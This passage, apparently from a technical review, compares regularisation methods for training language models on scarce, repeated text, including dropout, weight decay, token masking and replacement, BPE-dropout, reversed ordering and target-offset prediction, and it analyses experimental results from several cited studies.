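| Average | 46.83 | 49.95 | 51.30 |

Dropout clearly beats the baseline, but most of its lead over stronger weight decay comes from Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without Lambada, the lead shrinks from 1.35 points to about 0.5. Even the stronger weight decay was fairly mild. Gao and colleagues did not combine the two methods, so their results don't show whether the gains add up.

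### Dropout with heavy weight decay

There is a mathematical reason to expect the two methods to overlap. Suppose a model predicts a number y by adding up its activations h, each multiplied by a weight w, and training minimises squared error. Averaged over all dropout masks, the error is

(y − Σwh)² + p/(1 − p) × Σw²h²

The second term penalises large weights, much as an L2 penalty does, but most strongly where the activations are also large. This is only a guide, because language models are not linear and do not train on squared error. It suggests that a model with dropout may need less weight decay, and that dropout may help less when weight decay is already strong.

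In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that dropout of 0.1 cannot replace heavy weight decay when text is very scarce. They used this dropout rate in all their autoregressive runs on 100 million tokens. In one set of runs, they fixed the weight decay coefficient λ at 0.1 and the peak learning rate at 0.0002, and tuned only the number of epochs. At those settings, weight decay takes about 90 epochs to halve a weight, so dropout was almost the only regularisation. In the other set, they tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of epochs together.

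| Parameters | Loss with λ = 0.1 (nats) | Loss with tuned, heavy λ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 141 million | 3.945 | 3.471 |
| 257 million | 3.880 | 3.422 |
| 664 million | 3.822 | 3.367 |

The second recipe lowered the loss by about 0.46 nats at every size, though some of that reduction may come from the higher learning rates. These models had 0.15 to 0.7 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 5 in Gao and colleagues' experiment, which may be why mild dropout helped more in that experiment.

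With 200 million unique tokens, Xu and colleagues found that the best weight decay λ was 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.6 for models from 141 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues, who list no dropout among their settings, found that the best λ was exactly twice as high at similar sizes. Dropout could be replacing some of the weight decay in Xu and colleagues' runs, but the learning-rate schedules could also explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' learning rate stays at its peak for most of training, while Kim and colleagues' declines throughout. Xu and colleagues' average learning rate is therefore nearly twice as high relative to the peak, so half the λ gives almost the same total shrinkage.

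The Slowrun contest comes closest to testing dropout on top of heavy weight decay. qlabs-eng report that adding dropout improved their 2.7-billion-parameter model, and they settled on a dropout rate of p = 0.1 with weight decay of λ = 1.6. They do not say how large the improvement was. A later entry added layer dropout to a much-modified version of the recipe and lowered the best loss from 3.230 to 3.227, a gain too small to mean much without repeated runs.

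None of these studies isolates how much dropout contributes on top of heavy weight decay. Xu and colleagues kept dropout fixed while they varied weight decay, Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay but not dropout, and Gao and colleagues tested each method separately. To isolate dropout's contribution, a study would need to vary the dropout rate and retune weight decay at each rate, because a weight decay chosen without dropout could be too strong once dropout is added.

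## Masking and replacing input tokens

Token noise is a form of data augmentation that randomly changes some of the input tokens at each training step, while the model still has to predict the original passage. As with dropout, developers turn it off when they measure validation loss and after training.

Suppose the training text is "The cat sat on the mat". An autoregressive model reads the first five words and predicts the word that follows each one. The table shows the input and targets without noise and with three kinds of noise. Each word is one token, and ■ is the mask symbol.

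| Noise | Input | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | The · cat · sat · on · the | cat · sat · on · the · mat |
| Token masking | The · cat · ■ · on · the | cat · sat · on · the · mat |
| Random replacement | The · cat · violin · on · the | cat · sat · on · the · mat |
| Re-splitting | The · c · at · sat · on · the | c · at · sat · on · the · mat |

Token masking replaces each selected token with a special symbol that never occurs in ordinary text. Random replacement uses a token from the vocabulary instead, usually chosen uniformly at random. Both methods change only the input, so the model is still trained to predict the original tokens. For example, if "sat" is masked in "The cat sat on", the model still has to predict "sat" from "The cat", but it then has to predict "on" without seeing "sat".

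Re-splitting changes how the tokeniser divides the text but keeps every letter. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges common pairs into longer tokens. BPE-dropout, the usual form of re-splitting, skips some merges at random, so the model receives the same word as different tokens in different epochs. The targets also consist of these new tokens, but they still spell the same text.

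Even mild noise makes exact repetition rare. If 15 percent of input tokens are masked or replaced at random, the ten tokens before a given position all stay intact only about 20 percent of the time (0.85^10). A model that has memorised a passage can therefore rely less on the exact sequence to predict what follows.

Masking or replacing input tokens is an older idea than current language models. BERT learns by filling in masked words and BART by restoring corrupted passages, while word dropout hid random words from earlier translation and language models.

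### Masking at random rates

Gao and colleagues call their form of masking token dropout. For each passage, they draw a drop rate uniformly between 0 and 1, then drop each token with that probability. They replace each dropped token's input with a vector of zeros. They do not scale up the remaining tokens, because they want to imitate missing context. Diffusion language models also train on passages with widely varying shares of masked tokens, and Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether the masking alone would help an autoregressive model.

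Gao and colleagues used the same model and 120 epochs as in their tests of weight decay and dropout. With token dropout, validation loss kept falling instead of rising. When they tried lower drop ratios, 0.1 did not fully prevent the rise, but 0.3 and 0.5 did. The original version, with rates up to 1, had the highest loss early in training but later improved faster than the others. They conclude that heavier masking makes better use of scarce text.

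Masking raised average benchmark accuracy by 1.2 points, less than stronger weight decay or feed-forward dropout did. Gao and colleagues did not combine masking with stronger weight decay.

### A masked copy of each passage

Xu and colleagues tested that combination. In their method, masked-input regularisation, the model trains on each passage twice in the same step, once intact and once with some tokens masked:

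total loss = L(x) + λ′ × L(masked x)

Here x is the passage, L is the usual next-token loss, and λ′, which is unrelated to the weight decay coefficient λ, sets how much the masked copy counts. Keeping the intact copy means that every step includes text like what the model will see later. Each step takes about twice as much compute because the network processes both copies.

Xu and colleagues tuned the method on their largest model. They got the best results with λ′ = 0.4 and a masking rate drawn for each passage between 0 and 0.5, which masks a quarter of the tokens on average. Making the two losses' weights add up to 1 gave slightly worse results.

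The baseline used a tuned recipe with heavy weight decay and dropout of 0.1, and the masked-copy runs used the same settings. The number of epochs was already tuned, so the baseline probably would not have benefited from using the extra compute to train for longer. The table shows one set of runs on 100 million tokens of web text.

| Parameters | λ | Epochs | Loss without masked copy (nats) | Loss with masked copy (nats) |
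|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 32 | 3.616 | 3.614 |
| 141 million | 0.8 | 32 | 3.471 | 3.468 |
| 257 million | 1.6 | 16 | 3.422 | 3.405 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 16 | 3.367 | 3.333 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 16 | 3.340 | 3.308 |

Xu and colleagues repeated these runs with five random seeds, and the masked copy lowered the loss for every seed at every model size. The average reduction grew from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 at the two largest sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317.

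These gains are small for a doubling of compute, but using the extra compute for a larger model instead worked less well. In the table, the 664-million-parameter model with the masked copy has a lower loss than the 1.4-billion-parameter model without it, at about the same compute.

The method also lowered the loss on source code, by 0.008 to 0.020 nats at all five model sizes, with settings tuned only on web text. The gain did not increase steadily with model size. On larger web corpora of up to 400 million tokens, the masked copy lowered the loss for most combinations of model and corpus size. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had about the same effect as 1.3 times as much unique text.

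A token-by-token comparison of the two 1.4-billion-parameter models on validation text showed where the gain came from. The masked copy's loss was at least 1 nat lower on 6.6 percent of the tokens and at least 1 nat higher on 5.4 percent, so the average gain is the small net result of many large changes in both directions. Where the masked copy helped most, the correct next token was often a common word or a punctuation mark, but the text before it was unusual, with rare names, mixed scripts or broken words. This fits the idea that masking makes a model less dependent on every detail of the context.

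### A theorem about memorised context

Xu and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which masking prevents memorisation. Each training example has three parts. C is a detail that identifies one particular passage, S is a pattern that also occurs in other text, and Y is the token to predict, which can take only two values. The model predicts Y from the score

score = w · φ(C) + b · S

φ(C) turns the identifying detail into a list of numbers that gets longer as the model grows. The weights w hold what the model has memorised, and the weights b hold what it has learned about the general pattern. Training minimises the prediction loss plus a penalty on the size of w and b.

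Without masking, the model can fit every example through w alone. As the model grows, a smaller w is enough, so memorising carries almost no penalty, while using b always carries some. The best b therefore shrinks towards zero. On new text, the identifying details are unfamiliar and w contributes nothing, so the predictions are no better than guesses.

The masked copy changes this because it hides C and S independently, each with the probability r drawn for that passage. When it hides C but leaves S visible, only b can reduce the loss. This pushes the model towards the general pattern with strength λ′ times the average of r(1 − r). With Xu and colleagues' settings, that average is 1/6 and the strength is about 0.07. They prove that b then settles at a nonzero value, however large the model becomes.

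They also prove that the masked copy lowers the loss on new text if the model is large enough and the pattern in the training examples is close enough to the general pattern. For logistic loss, the two-choice version of cross-entropy, the proof also requires b to stay small. For a fixed amount of text, the gain grows with model size. This happened on web text but not on code.

The proof assumes that the capacity to memorise grows without limit while the penalty on w stays fixed, but in Xu and colleagues' tuning the best weight decay rose eightfold from the smallest model to the largest. The proof also assumes that identifying details never help with new text and are separate from the general patterns, which is rarely true of sentences. Taken literally, it implies that a very large model trained without masking learns nothing general, yet Xu and colleagues' models without the masked copy kept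 improving with size. The theorem therefore offers a plausible reason for the gain but no estimate of how large it should be.

### Masking only the predictable tokens

*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* proposes a selective method, EntroDrop, for further training an existing model on a small specialised corpus. The researchers first trained a model on mathematics text for up to 180 epochs. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at about epoch 50 and then dropped sharply. They then sorted the validation tokens by how confidently the original model had predicted them. Loss on the most predictable half fell quickly and stayed near zero, while loss on the least predictable quarter fell at first and then rose markedly.

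They conclude that the model learns the predictable tokens early and overfits to them, while its predictions for the other tokens get worse. In their measurements, the model did learn the predictable tokens early, but its validation loss on them never rose, so it did not overfit to them in the usual sense. Only its predictions for the unpredictable tokens got worse.

EntroDrop masks only predictable tokens. Before training, the original model processes the corpus once and calculates the entropy of its prediction at each token, which is low when the model is confident of what comes next. In each passage, only the half of the tokens with the lowest entropy can be masked. At every training step, the method draws a masking rate between 0 and a maximum and applies it to those tokens. The maximum grows during training:

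maximum rate at step j = γ / (1 + e^(−k × (j − j₀)))

γ is the final maximum, k sets how abruptly the rate rises, and j₀ is the step at which it reaches half of γ. The researchers place j₀ where an unmasked model starts to overfit, so they first need a run without masking to find it. Starting with little noise lets the model learn as fast as usual in the early epochs. A fixed rate slowed early learning in their comparison.

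With the preferred γ of 0.1, EntroDrop masks only about 2.5 percent of the tokens on average, even at full strength. It masks tokens in the scarce text but not in the general text in the training mix. It replaces each masked token's embedding with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, because using zeros often made training diverge.

The researchers argue that masking predictable tokens avoids training repeatedly on what the model already knows. But the method hides these tokens only in the input, so the model still has to predict them. Masking them is more likely to help by keeping the informative words in the context. In mathematics text, hiding a number can make the next steps unpredictable, while hiding "the" rarely does.

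One experiment compared EntroDrop with other regularisers on three published models. Mathematics text made up 60 percent of the training tokens and came from a corpus of 20 million tokens, so the smallest model was trained on it about 90 times and the two larger ones about 30 times. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks at its best checkpoint. NEFTune, one of the other regularisers, adds random noise to the embeddings.

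| Method | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.5 | 54.1 | 50.6 |
| Weight decay | 44.7 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| Dropout on activations | 45.0 | 54.1 | 51.4 |
| NEFTune | 44.9 | 54.3 | 50.9 |
| Random masking | 44.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 |
| EntroDrop | 45.5 | 55.0 | 51.8 |

EntroDrop comes first on all three models, but by less than a point each time, and differences of that size are probably due to chance. The weight decay results support this. The learning rate peaked at 0.00001 and λ was at most 0.5, so over the roughly 480 steps of the 8-billion-parameter run, weight decay could shrink a weight by no more than about 0.24 percent, yet accuracy rose by 0.9 points. Because the weight decay was so weak, the experiment also does not test EntroDrop against heavy weight decay.

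The evidence for masking predictable tokens rather than random ones is mixed. On mathematics, with the smallest model, masking the predictable half gave 45.3 percent accuracy, compared with 44.8 for masking either the unpredictable half or random tokens. On code, EntroDrop reached 33.0 percent and random masking 32.9, while the baseline reached 29.0. Choosing which tokens to mask therefore made almost no difference on code.

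Masking delayed overfitting, but lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy. Without masking, validation loss reached its minimum of 0.704 nats at epoch 25. The minimum was 0.689 at epoch 50 with γ = 0.1, and 0.670 after more than 125 epochs with γ = 0.4. Accuracy on mathematics was highest with γ = 0.1. With γ = 0.4 it was 42.7 percent, lower than the 44.3 percent without masking.

### Replacement compared with masking

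Chen and colleagues compared masking and random replacement in the experiment with a 150-million-parameter model trained on 75 million tokens. The rate is the chance that a given input token is masked or replaced. All of these models eventually overfitted, so the lowest validation loss recorded for each is its true minimum.

| Noise | Rate | Loss minimum (nats) | Epoch of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
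| None | – | 4.015 | 16 |
| Masking | 15% | 3.910 | 28 |
| Masking | 30% | 3.923 | 40 |
| Replacement | 5% | 3.912 | 20 |
| Replacement | 15% | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replacement | 30% | 3.865 | 44 |

Every kind of noise lowered the minimum loss and delayed it. Replacement beat masking by 0.069 nats at 15 percent and 0.058 at 30 percent, the two rates tested for both. Replacing 5 percent of the tokens worked about as well as masking 15 percent. Replacement also did better than masking in combination with right-to-left prediction.

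These losses were measured before the final decay of the learning rate. Chen and colleagues later applied the decay to eight configurations, and the gap between the baseline (4.000) and 15 percent replacement (3.826) stayed at 0.174 nats. The eight did not include masking alone, so how it compares with replacement after the decay is unknown.

They suggest two reasons for the difference. A mask symbol marks a gap, whereas the model has to work out from context that a replaced token is wrong, which is harder. The mask symbol also never appears after training, so a model trained with masks learns to handle an input it will not receive again.

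The first reason depends on the replacements being plausible, and many are not. Chen and colleagues drew them uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary of a multilingual tokeniser, so an English sentence could receive a fragment of Chinese or Russian. Shin and Kim found that 34 percent of such replacements on Korean web text were tokens that occur nowhere in the training corpus, as were 64 percent on Japanese and nearly all on chess games. A model can recognise these tokens as noise at once, so much random replacement resembles masking with thousands of different mask symbols. No one has tested whether drawing only plausible tokens would work better.

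### What replacement costs

Replacement also teaches the model to distrust its input, which does harm when the input is clean. Shin and Kim calculated this cost for their artificial text, in which each token depends only on the one before it. A model that reads a token c cannot be sure that c is genuine, so its best prediction for the next token is a mixture:

best prediction = α × P + (1 − α) × π

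P gives the true probabilities of the tokens that follow c, and π gives how common each token is in the corpus overall. α is the probability that c is genuine:

α = (1 − p) × π(c) / [(1 − p) × π(c) + p × q(c)]

where p is the replacement rate and q(c) is the chance that the noise picks c. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and p is 0.15. If c makes up 1 percent of the text, α is 0.98 and the prediction hardly changes. If c makes up only 0.1 percent, α is 0.85. When the true next token then has a probability of 0.9 and makes up 1 percent of the text, the mixture gives it only 0.77, which adds 0.16 nats to the loss.

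Mixing in π makes predictions much worse when the next token is predictable, because P is then far from π. It does little harm when the next token is nearly random, since P and π are then similar. The mixture helps later, once the model has started to make overconfident predictions from memorised text, because it moderates them by pulling them towards π.

Shin and Kim split the final loss into four parts to measure harm and benefit separately. The first is the lowest loss that any model could reach, which they can calculate because the text is artificial. The second is the model's additional loss even with abundant text, the third is the extra loss at the minimum of the loss curve when text is scarce, and the fourth is the rise after that minimum. The table shows the results in nats for three versions of the text.

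| Text | Lowest possible loss | Replacement | Added with abundant text | Added by scarcity at the minimum | Rise after the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable | 1.65 | no | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2.29 |
| | | yes | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.41 |
| Less predictable | 5.02 | no | 0.07 | 0.21 | 4.78 |
| | | yes | 0.12 | 0.16 | 2.02 |
| Least predictable | 6.81 | no | 0.07 | 0.06 | 5.39 |
| | | yes | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.05 |

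With abundant text, replacing tokens only raised the loss, by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. On the two less predictable texts, it reduced the extra loss caused by scarce text by about the same amount, so the minimum loss did not change and the only benefit was a smaller rise after the minimum. On the most predictable text, it raised the minimum by 0.12 nats and did not reduce the later rise.

### Ten kinds of real text

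Shin and Kim then trained a 336-million-parameter model on ten real corpora of 2.3 to 7.4 million tokens, with and without replacing 15 percent of the input tokens. Training on the larger corpora lasted about 22 epochs. The table shows how much replacement lowered the loss, so a negative number means replacement raised it.

| Corpus | Lower minimum loss by (nats) | Lower final loss by (nats) |
|---|---|---|
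| Korean web text | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Japanese web text | 0.09 | 1.14 |
| Korean speech transcripts | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Source code | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chess games | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Database table definitions | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Table definitions with queries | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| System logs | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Road accident records | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Census records | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Replacement lowered the final loss on nine of the ten corpora, although the two differences on database text are within the variation between runs. The gains in minimum loss are much smaller, and several are also within that variation. Even so, replacement did better on minimum loss here than on artificial text, where it never helped under the same training recipe. This is probably because the model can recognise replacements in real text, so it does not need to discount the genuine tokens. Shin and Kim calculated that the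 average discount on a genuine token, 1 − α, was at most 0.06 on the real corpora and about 0.14 to 0.15 on the artificial text.

The harm on census records fits the idea that replacement is a poor choice for very predictable text, since file compression shrinks these records to about 5 percent of their original size. But replacement did not harm the system logs and accident records, which compress almost as well, to between 6 and 7 percent. Shin and Kim also measured 64 corpora that no program had generated, and the most repetitive, a collection of Go source code, compressed to 9 percent. Ordinary prose and code are therefore far from the level at which replacement caused harm, though one harmed corpus is not enough to establish where the threshold lies.

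The best replacement rate depends on when training stops. On Korean web text, the reduction in final loss grew steadily with the rate, from 0.51 nats at 5 percent to 1.85 at 50 percent. The minimum loss fell most at a rate of 10 percent, by 0.09 nats, and rose by 0.10 at 50 percent. A similar effect may explain the conflicting findings on how much to mask. Gao and colleagues favoured heavy masking after 120 epochs at a constant learning rate, while Chen and colleagues, who compared minimum losses, found that 15 percent worked better than 30.

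### Token noise under heavy weight decay

The claim that replacement beats masking rests mainly on an experiment by Chen and colleagues that used very little weight decay. With λ = 0.033 and a learning rate of 0.0006, weight decay takes about 35,000 steps to halve a weight, compared with 144 to 289 steps in Kim and colleagues' tuned runs. Replacement's advantage could therefore have come from making up for regularisation that weight decay should have provided.

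Shin and Kim checked this for replacement by raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5. Replacement still removed 46 percent of the rise after the minimum on Korean web text and 39 percent on code. It also lowered the minimum on the Korean text and left it unchanged on code. But at their learning rate of 0.0003, even λ = 0.5 acts slowly, taking about ten epochs to halve a weight. They ran only two seeds per corpus and did not test masking.

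Xu and colleagues' runs suggest that heavy weight decay would remove much of the gain from replacing tokens at this size. They trained a 141-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is close to Chen and colleagues' setting. The tuned recipe with heavy weight decay lowered the loss by 0.47 nats, and adding the masked copy lowered it by only another 0.003. In Chen and colleagues' runs, replacement lowered the loss by 0.17 nats without heavy decay. However, the two studies used different tokenisers and recipes, and Xu and colleagues tested masking, not replacement.

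The effect of model size is also unsettled. Shin and Kim found that replacement helped a smaller model more. On Korean web text, it removed 53 percent of the rise in loss after the minimum at 134 million parameters and lowered the minimum by 0.15 nats. At 336 million parameters, the figures were 35 percent and 0.06 nats. Xu and colleagues' masked copy helped larger models more. Shin and Kim used the same weight decay at both sizes and only about 7 million tokens. Xu and colleagues retuned weight decay for each size and used at least 100 million tokens. Either difference could explain the opposite trends.

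A direct test would be to train the same model with masking, with replacement and with neither, retuning weight decay for each. Until someone does this, the advantage of replacement is established only for models with weak weight decay. For a developer who already uses heavy weight decay, the evidence for the masked copy is stronger, but that method takes twice the compute per step.

### Re-splitting words

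Chai and Xiong tested BPE-dropout on a model with 45 million parameters, trained on CommonCrawl text for 1 to 16 epochs without weight decay or ordinary dropout. They used a BPE-dropout rate of 0.05 and measured the loss on text split into tokens in the standard way. Every version of the model read the same bytes in the same order.

Re-splitting raised the loss when the model read the text only a few times, by 0.021 bits per byte after one epoch and by 0.010 after four. It lowered the loss by 0.022 after 8 epochs and by 0.154 (about 0.43 nats per token at four bytes per token) after 16. Between the 4-epoch and 16-epoch runs, the loss rose by 0.218 bits per byte without re-splitting and by 0.054 with it.

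As with replacement, re-splitting makes the model worse at first, because it learns from unusual word pieces that rarely appear later. It also produces more tokens from the same text, so each epoch takes more compute.

Chai and Xiong also tried switching BPE-dropout off before the end of training, so that the model would finish on normally split text. Switching it off for the last 20 percent of training was better than continuous use by 0.015 bits per byte in runs of up to 4 epochs, but worse by 0.038 in 16-epoch runs. In a 16-epoch run, the last 20 percent is more than three epochs of identical tokens, which may be enough for overfitting to resume. The best schedule therefore depends on the planned number of epochs.

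## Changing the order of the text and the prediction target

Token noise gives a model a slightly wrong copy of each passage. A model can also train on the intact passage by reading it backwards, reading its parts in a different order, or predicting a token further ahead than the next one. Each of these methods gives the model new predictions to learn from the same text.

### Many orders for one text

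The probability of a passage is a product with one factor per token. The chain rule of probability allows the factors to come in any order, so a passage of three tokens x, y and z has the probability

p(x) × p(y given x) × p(z given x and y)

and equally

p(z) × p(y given z) × p(x given y and z)

The first form, used in ordinary training, predicts from left to right, and the second predicts from right to left. Each way of writing the product is called a factorisation. A passage of T tokens has T! factorisations, so a passage of six tokens has 720.

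Suppose that "San Francisco" is 1 in 1,000 of the two-word names in a corpus. One name in 250 starts with "San", and a quarter of those continue with "Francisco". From left to right, a model that has learned these frequencies has a loss of ln 250 = 5.52 nats on "San" and ln 4 = 1.39 nats on "Francisco". If no other name ends in "Francisco", the losses from right to left are ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats on "Francisco" and 0 on "San". The total is 6.91 nats in both directions, but the model has to learn different probabilities to reach it.

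Because the total is the same, the lowest possible loss does not depend on the order, as Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, but the speed of learning does. They trained several models on web text, each in one fixed order. The model with the natural order learned much faster than the one with a random order. A third, which read blocks of text from left to right but shuffled the tokens inside each block, fell in between.

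Training in many orders dates back at least to *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019). For each passage, the model drew a random order and predicted the tokens in that order. This let a left-to-right kind of model use context from both sides, which helps with tasks such as answering questions about a text. The method was not designed to address training on repeated data.

After reading "The" and "mat" in "The cat sat on the mat", a model like XLNet, which predicts words in arbitrary orders, might next have to predict any of the other four words. A standard transformer does not receive the position of its next target, so it would make the same prediction for all four. Yang, Dai and colleagues therefore changed the attention layers to supply that position. Learning was still slow, so they made XLNet predict only the last part of each order, where it has the most context.

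Training on a text in several orders could limit overfitting because memorising a continuation helps in only one direction. A model that has memorised "mat" as the word after "The cat sat on the" gains little from this when it has to predict "the" from "mat". The same weights serve both tasks, so training reinforces patterns that help in both directions more than the exact wording of one passage.

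### Right-to-left, fill-in-the-middle and target offset

Chen and colleagues tested three methods of this kind on the same 150-million-parameter model they used for token noise. They marked each task with control tokens, special symbols that never occur in ordinary text. The table shows the model's input and prediction targets for a six-word passage, with each word as one token. Italics describe the control tokens, and a dash marks a position with no scored prediction.

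| Task | Input | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | *forward* · The · cat · sat · on · the | The · cat · sat · on · the · mat |
| Right-to-left | *backward* · mat · the · on · sat · cat | mat · the · on · sat · cat · The |
| Fill-in-the-middle | *first part* · The · cat · *second part* · the · mat · *middle* · sat | The · cat · *second part* · the · mat · *middle* · sat · on |
| Offset of 2 | *two ahead* · The · cat · sat · on · the | – · sat · on · the · mat · – |
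| Right-to-left, offset of 2 | *backward* · *two ahead* · mat · the · on · sat | – · – · on · sat · cat · The |

In right-to-left prediction, the model reads each passage in either normal or reversed order, chosen at random. Only the order of the tokens is reversed, so the spelling within each token stays the same. Unlike XLNet, this method moves the tokens to new positions, so the last token comes first. A single control token is enough to indicate the direction, since the next target is always the adjacent token.

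Earlier work used reversal for other purposes. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) used it to help models recall facts in the opposite direction from how the text states them. It argues that reversed text acts as a separate language, so training on it does not interfere with learning the ordinary one. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) also reverses all tokens, and notes that other studies kept whole words or names intact when reversing text.

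Fill-in-the-middle cuts a passage at two random points into a beginning, a middle and an end. Half of the rearranged passages then run beginning, end, middle, and the other half run end, beginning, middle. The model therefore sees the text on both sides before it predicts the middle. It also predicts the beginning and the end, so the loss covers the whole passage. Developers mostly use the method for code, where a programmer may want to insert lines into an existing file.

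Target offset prediction keeps the text in order but changes the target. Instead of the next token, the model predicts the token i places ahead, and the method draws i once per passage. Chen and colleagues compared two ways of drawing it from the numbers 1 to n. Uniform weights make every offset equally likely. Exponential weights make the probability of i proportional to e^(−(i−1)), which for n = 5 gives offsets of 1 to 5 the following shares of passages:

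| Offset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 64% | 23% | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Uniform weights | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With an offset greater than 1, the model predicts a token without seeing the ones just before it, which are usually the most useful. In "The cat sat", for example, predicting "sat" from "The" alone is the same problem as ordinary prediction with "cat" masked. The lowest possible loss is therefore higher than for next-token prediction. Reversing the text leaves the lowest possible loss unchanged, because it only factorises the joint probability of the same tokens in a different order.

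Multi-token prediction is a better-known relative of target offset. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes its original form as using several independent output layers to predict the next k tokens at the same time. Multi-token prediction always keeps ordinary next-token prediction in the loss, while offset training replaces it in some passages. Multi-token prediction does not reliably help small models. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean language model, compared the two objectives in otherwise identical training and kept next-token prediction, which was more stable and efficient with a small model and limited data. The comparison covered efficiency and benchmark scores but did not measure overfitting.

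### The methods on their own

The first row of the table is ordinary training. The last column, calculated from the mixing rates, gives the number of times the model had trained on an average passage in ordinary form, with the next token as its target, when validation loss reached its minimum.

| Method | Loss minimum (nats) | Epoch of the minimum | Ordinary readings by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 | 16 |
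| Right-to-left, 25% of passages | 3.942 | 24 | 18 |
| Right-to-left, 50% of passages | 3.910 | 32 | 16 |
| Fill-in-the-middle, 50% of passages | 3.947 | 16 | 8 |
| Offset up to 2, uniform | 3.890 | 24 | 12 |
| Offset up to 5, uniform | 4.016 | 32 | 6 |
| Offset up to 5, exponential | 3.870 | 60 | 38 |

Right-to-left prediction lowered the minimum by 0.105 nats when it covered half of the passages, and it doubled the number of epochs before overfitting. The last column shows that the model still reached its minimum after 16 to 18 forward readings of the text, about the same as without reversal. The reversed readings in between seem to have improved the model without bringing overfitting any closer. The match is approximate because Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every four epochs.

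The exponential offset gave the best result of the three methods, and its loss was still near its minimum at epoch 100. Of all the methods used alone, including token noise, it was the only one whose validation loss occasionally spiked during training. The simpler offset of up to 2 came within 0.020 nats of the exponential offset's result in well under half the epochs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure of uniform weights over five offsets to the loss of useful signal, and call the exponential version an implicit curriculum. But a curriculum normally gets harder during training, and these weights stay fixed. A simpler explanation is that the exponential version trains 64 percent of passages on the task that validation measures, compared with 20 percent for the uniform version. The uniform version also uses offsets 4 and 5 for 40 percent of passages, and the exponential version for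 only 4 percent, so it is unclear whether long offsets are harmful or the model just needs enough training at offset 1. Keeping 64 percent of passages at offset 1 and spreading the rest evenly over offsets 2 to 5 would separate the two explanations.

### Why fill-in-the-middle did worse

Chen and colleagues conclude that fill-in-the-middle gives no benefit, because it rearranges text into a format too far from the left-to-right task used for validation. Their figures only partly support this. Fill-in-the-middle lowered the minimum validation loss by 0.068 nats relative to the baseline, nearly as much as the 0.073 gained by reversing a quarter of the passages. But it did not delay overfitting. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 16, the same epoch as the baseline's, and then climbed more steeply. A developer who stops training at the minimum would still gain from it, although less than from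 reversing half of the passages. Chen and colleagues did not apply the final learning-rate decay to this configuration, so it is unknown whether the gain would remain after the decay.

The explanation is also doubtful. Each passage in the experiment is about 2,000 tokens long, and fill-in-the-middle cuts it in only two places. Within each piece, every token still follows the same token as in the original text, so nearly all the predictions are ordinary next-token predictions with part of the distant context missing. Right-to-left prediction changes all of them. By this measure, fill-in-the-middle is closer to the validation task than right-to-left prediction, so if the explanation were right, the result should have been the opposite.

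Fill-in-the-middle may instead have failed to delay overfitting because it changes too little. A model that has memorised long stretches of a passage can still use them within each piece. If we count the rearranged passages as ordinary readings, the model reached its minimum after 16 readings, again matching the baseline and the two right-to-left runs.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is that the rearranged text differs too much from the validation task, rearranging fewer passages should help. If the problem is that the rearranged pieces are too long and familiar, cutting each passage into many short pieces should delay overfitting, even though the result looks less like normal text.

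Other evidence suggests that a model does not need to see much text in ordinary order. Xue, Xie and colleagues trained a model of about 350 million parameters on 90 percent of its passages in random order and the other 10 percent left to right. They gave the model the position of each target, as XLNet does. Adding the left-to-right passages greatly improved left-to-right predictions and, less expectedly, random-order predictions too. The model had a left-to-right perplexity of 31.5 on one Wikipedia test set, against 31.8 for GPT-2 of the same size, but was clearly worse on LAMBADA, with 42.4 against 35.7. The study did not look at repeated text, so its result concerns how well skills carry over between orders, not how to delay overfitting.

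### Combining the methods

Chen and colleagues then combined the methods with each other and with token noise, applying the noise first and then reordering the text and choosing the target. In this table, "offset 5" means exponential weights over offsets up to 5, "offset 2" means uniform weights over offsets up to 2, and right-to-left prediction always covers half of the passages. The last column compares each combination with the best single method in it, and a negative number means the combination did better. The comparison leaves out 5 percent masking because Chen and colleagues did not test it alone.

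| Combination | Loss minimum (nats) | Epoch of the minimum | Difference from best ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.841 | 44 | −0.029 |
| Right-to-left + offset 2 | 3.863 | 96 | −0.027 |
| 5% replacement + right-to-left | 3.877 | 48 | −0.033 |
| 15% replacement + right-to-left | 3.887 | 104 | +0.046 |
| 5% masking + right-to-left | 3.897 | 40 | −0.013 |
| 15% masking + right-to-left | 3.963 | 64 | +0.053 |
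| 5% masking + offset 2 | 3.937 | 24 | +0.047 |
| 15% replacement + offset 5 | 3.995 | 44 | +0.154 |
| 15% masking + offset 2 | 4.004 | 40 | +0.114 |
| 5% replacement + right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.805 | 68 | −0.065 |
| 15% replacement + right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.879 | 292 | +0.038 |
| 15% masking + right-to-left + offset 5 | 3.941 | 88 | +0.071 |
| 15% masking + right-to-left + offset 2 | 4.003 | 176 | +0.113 |

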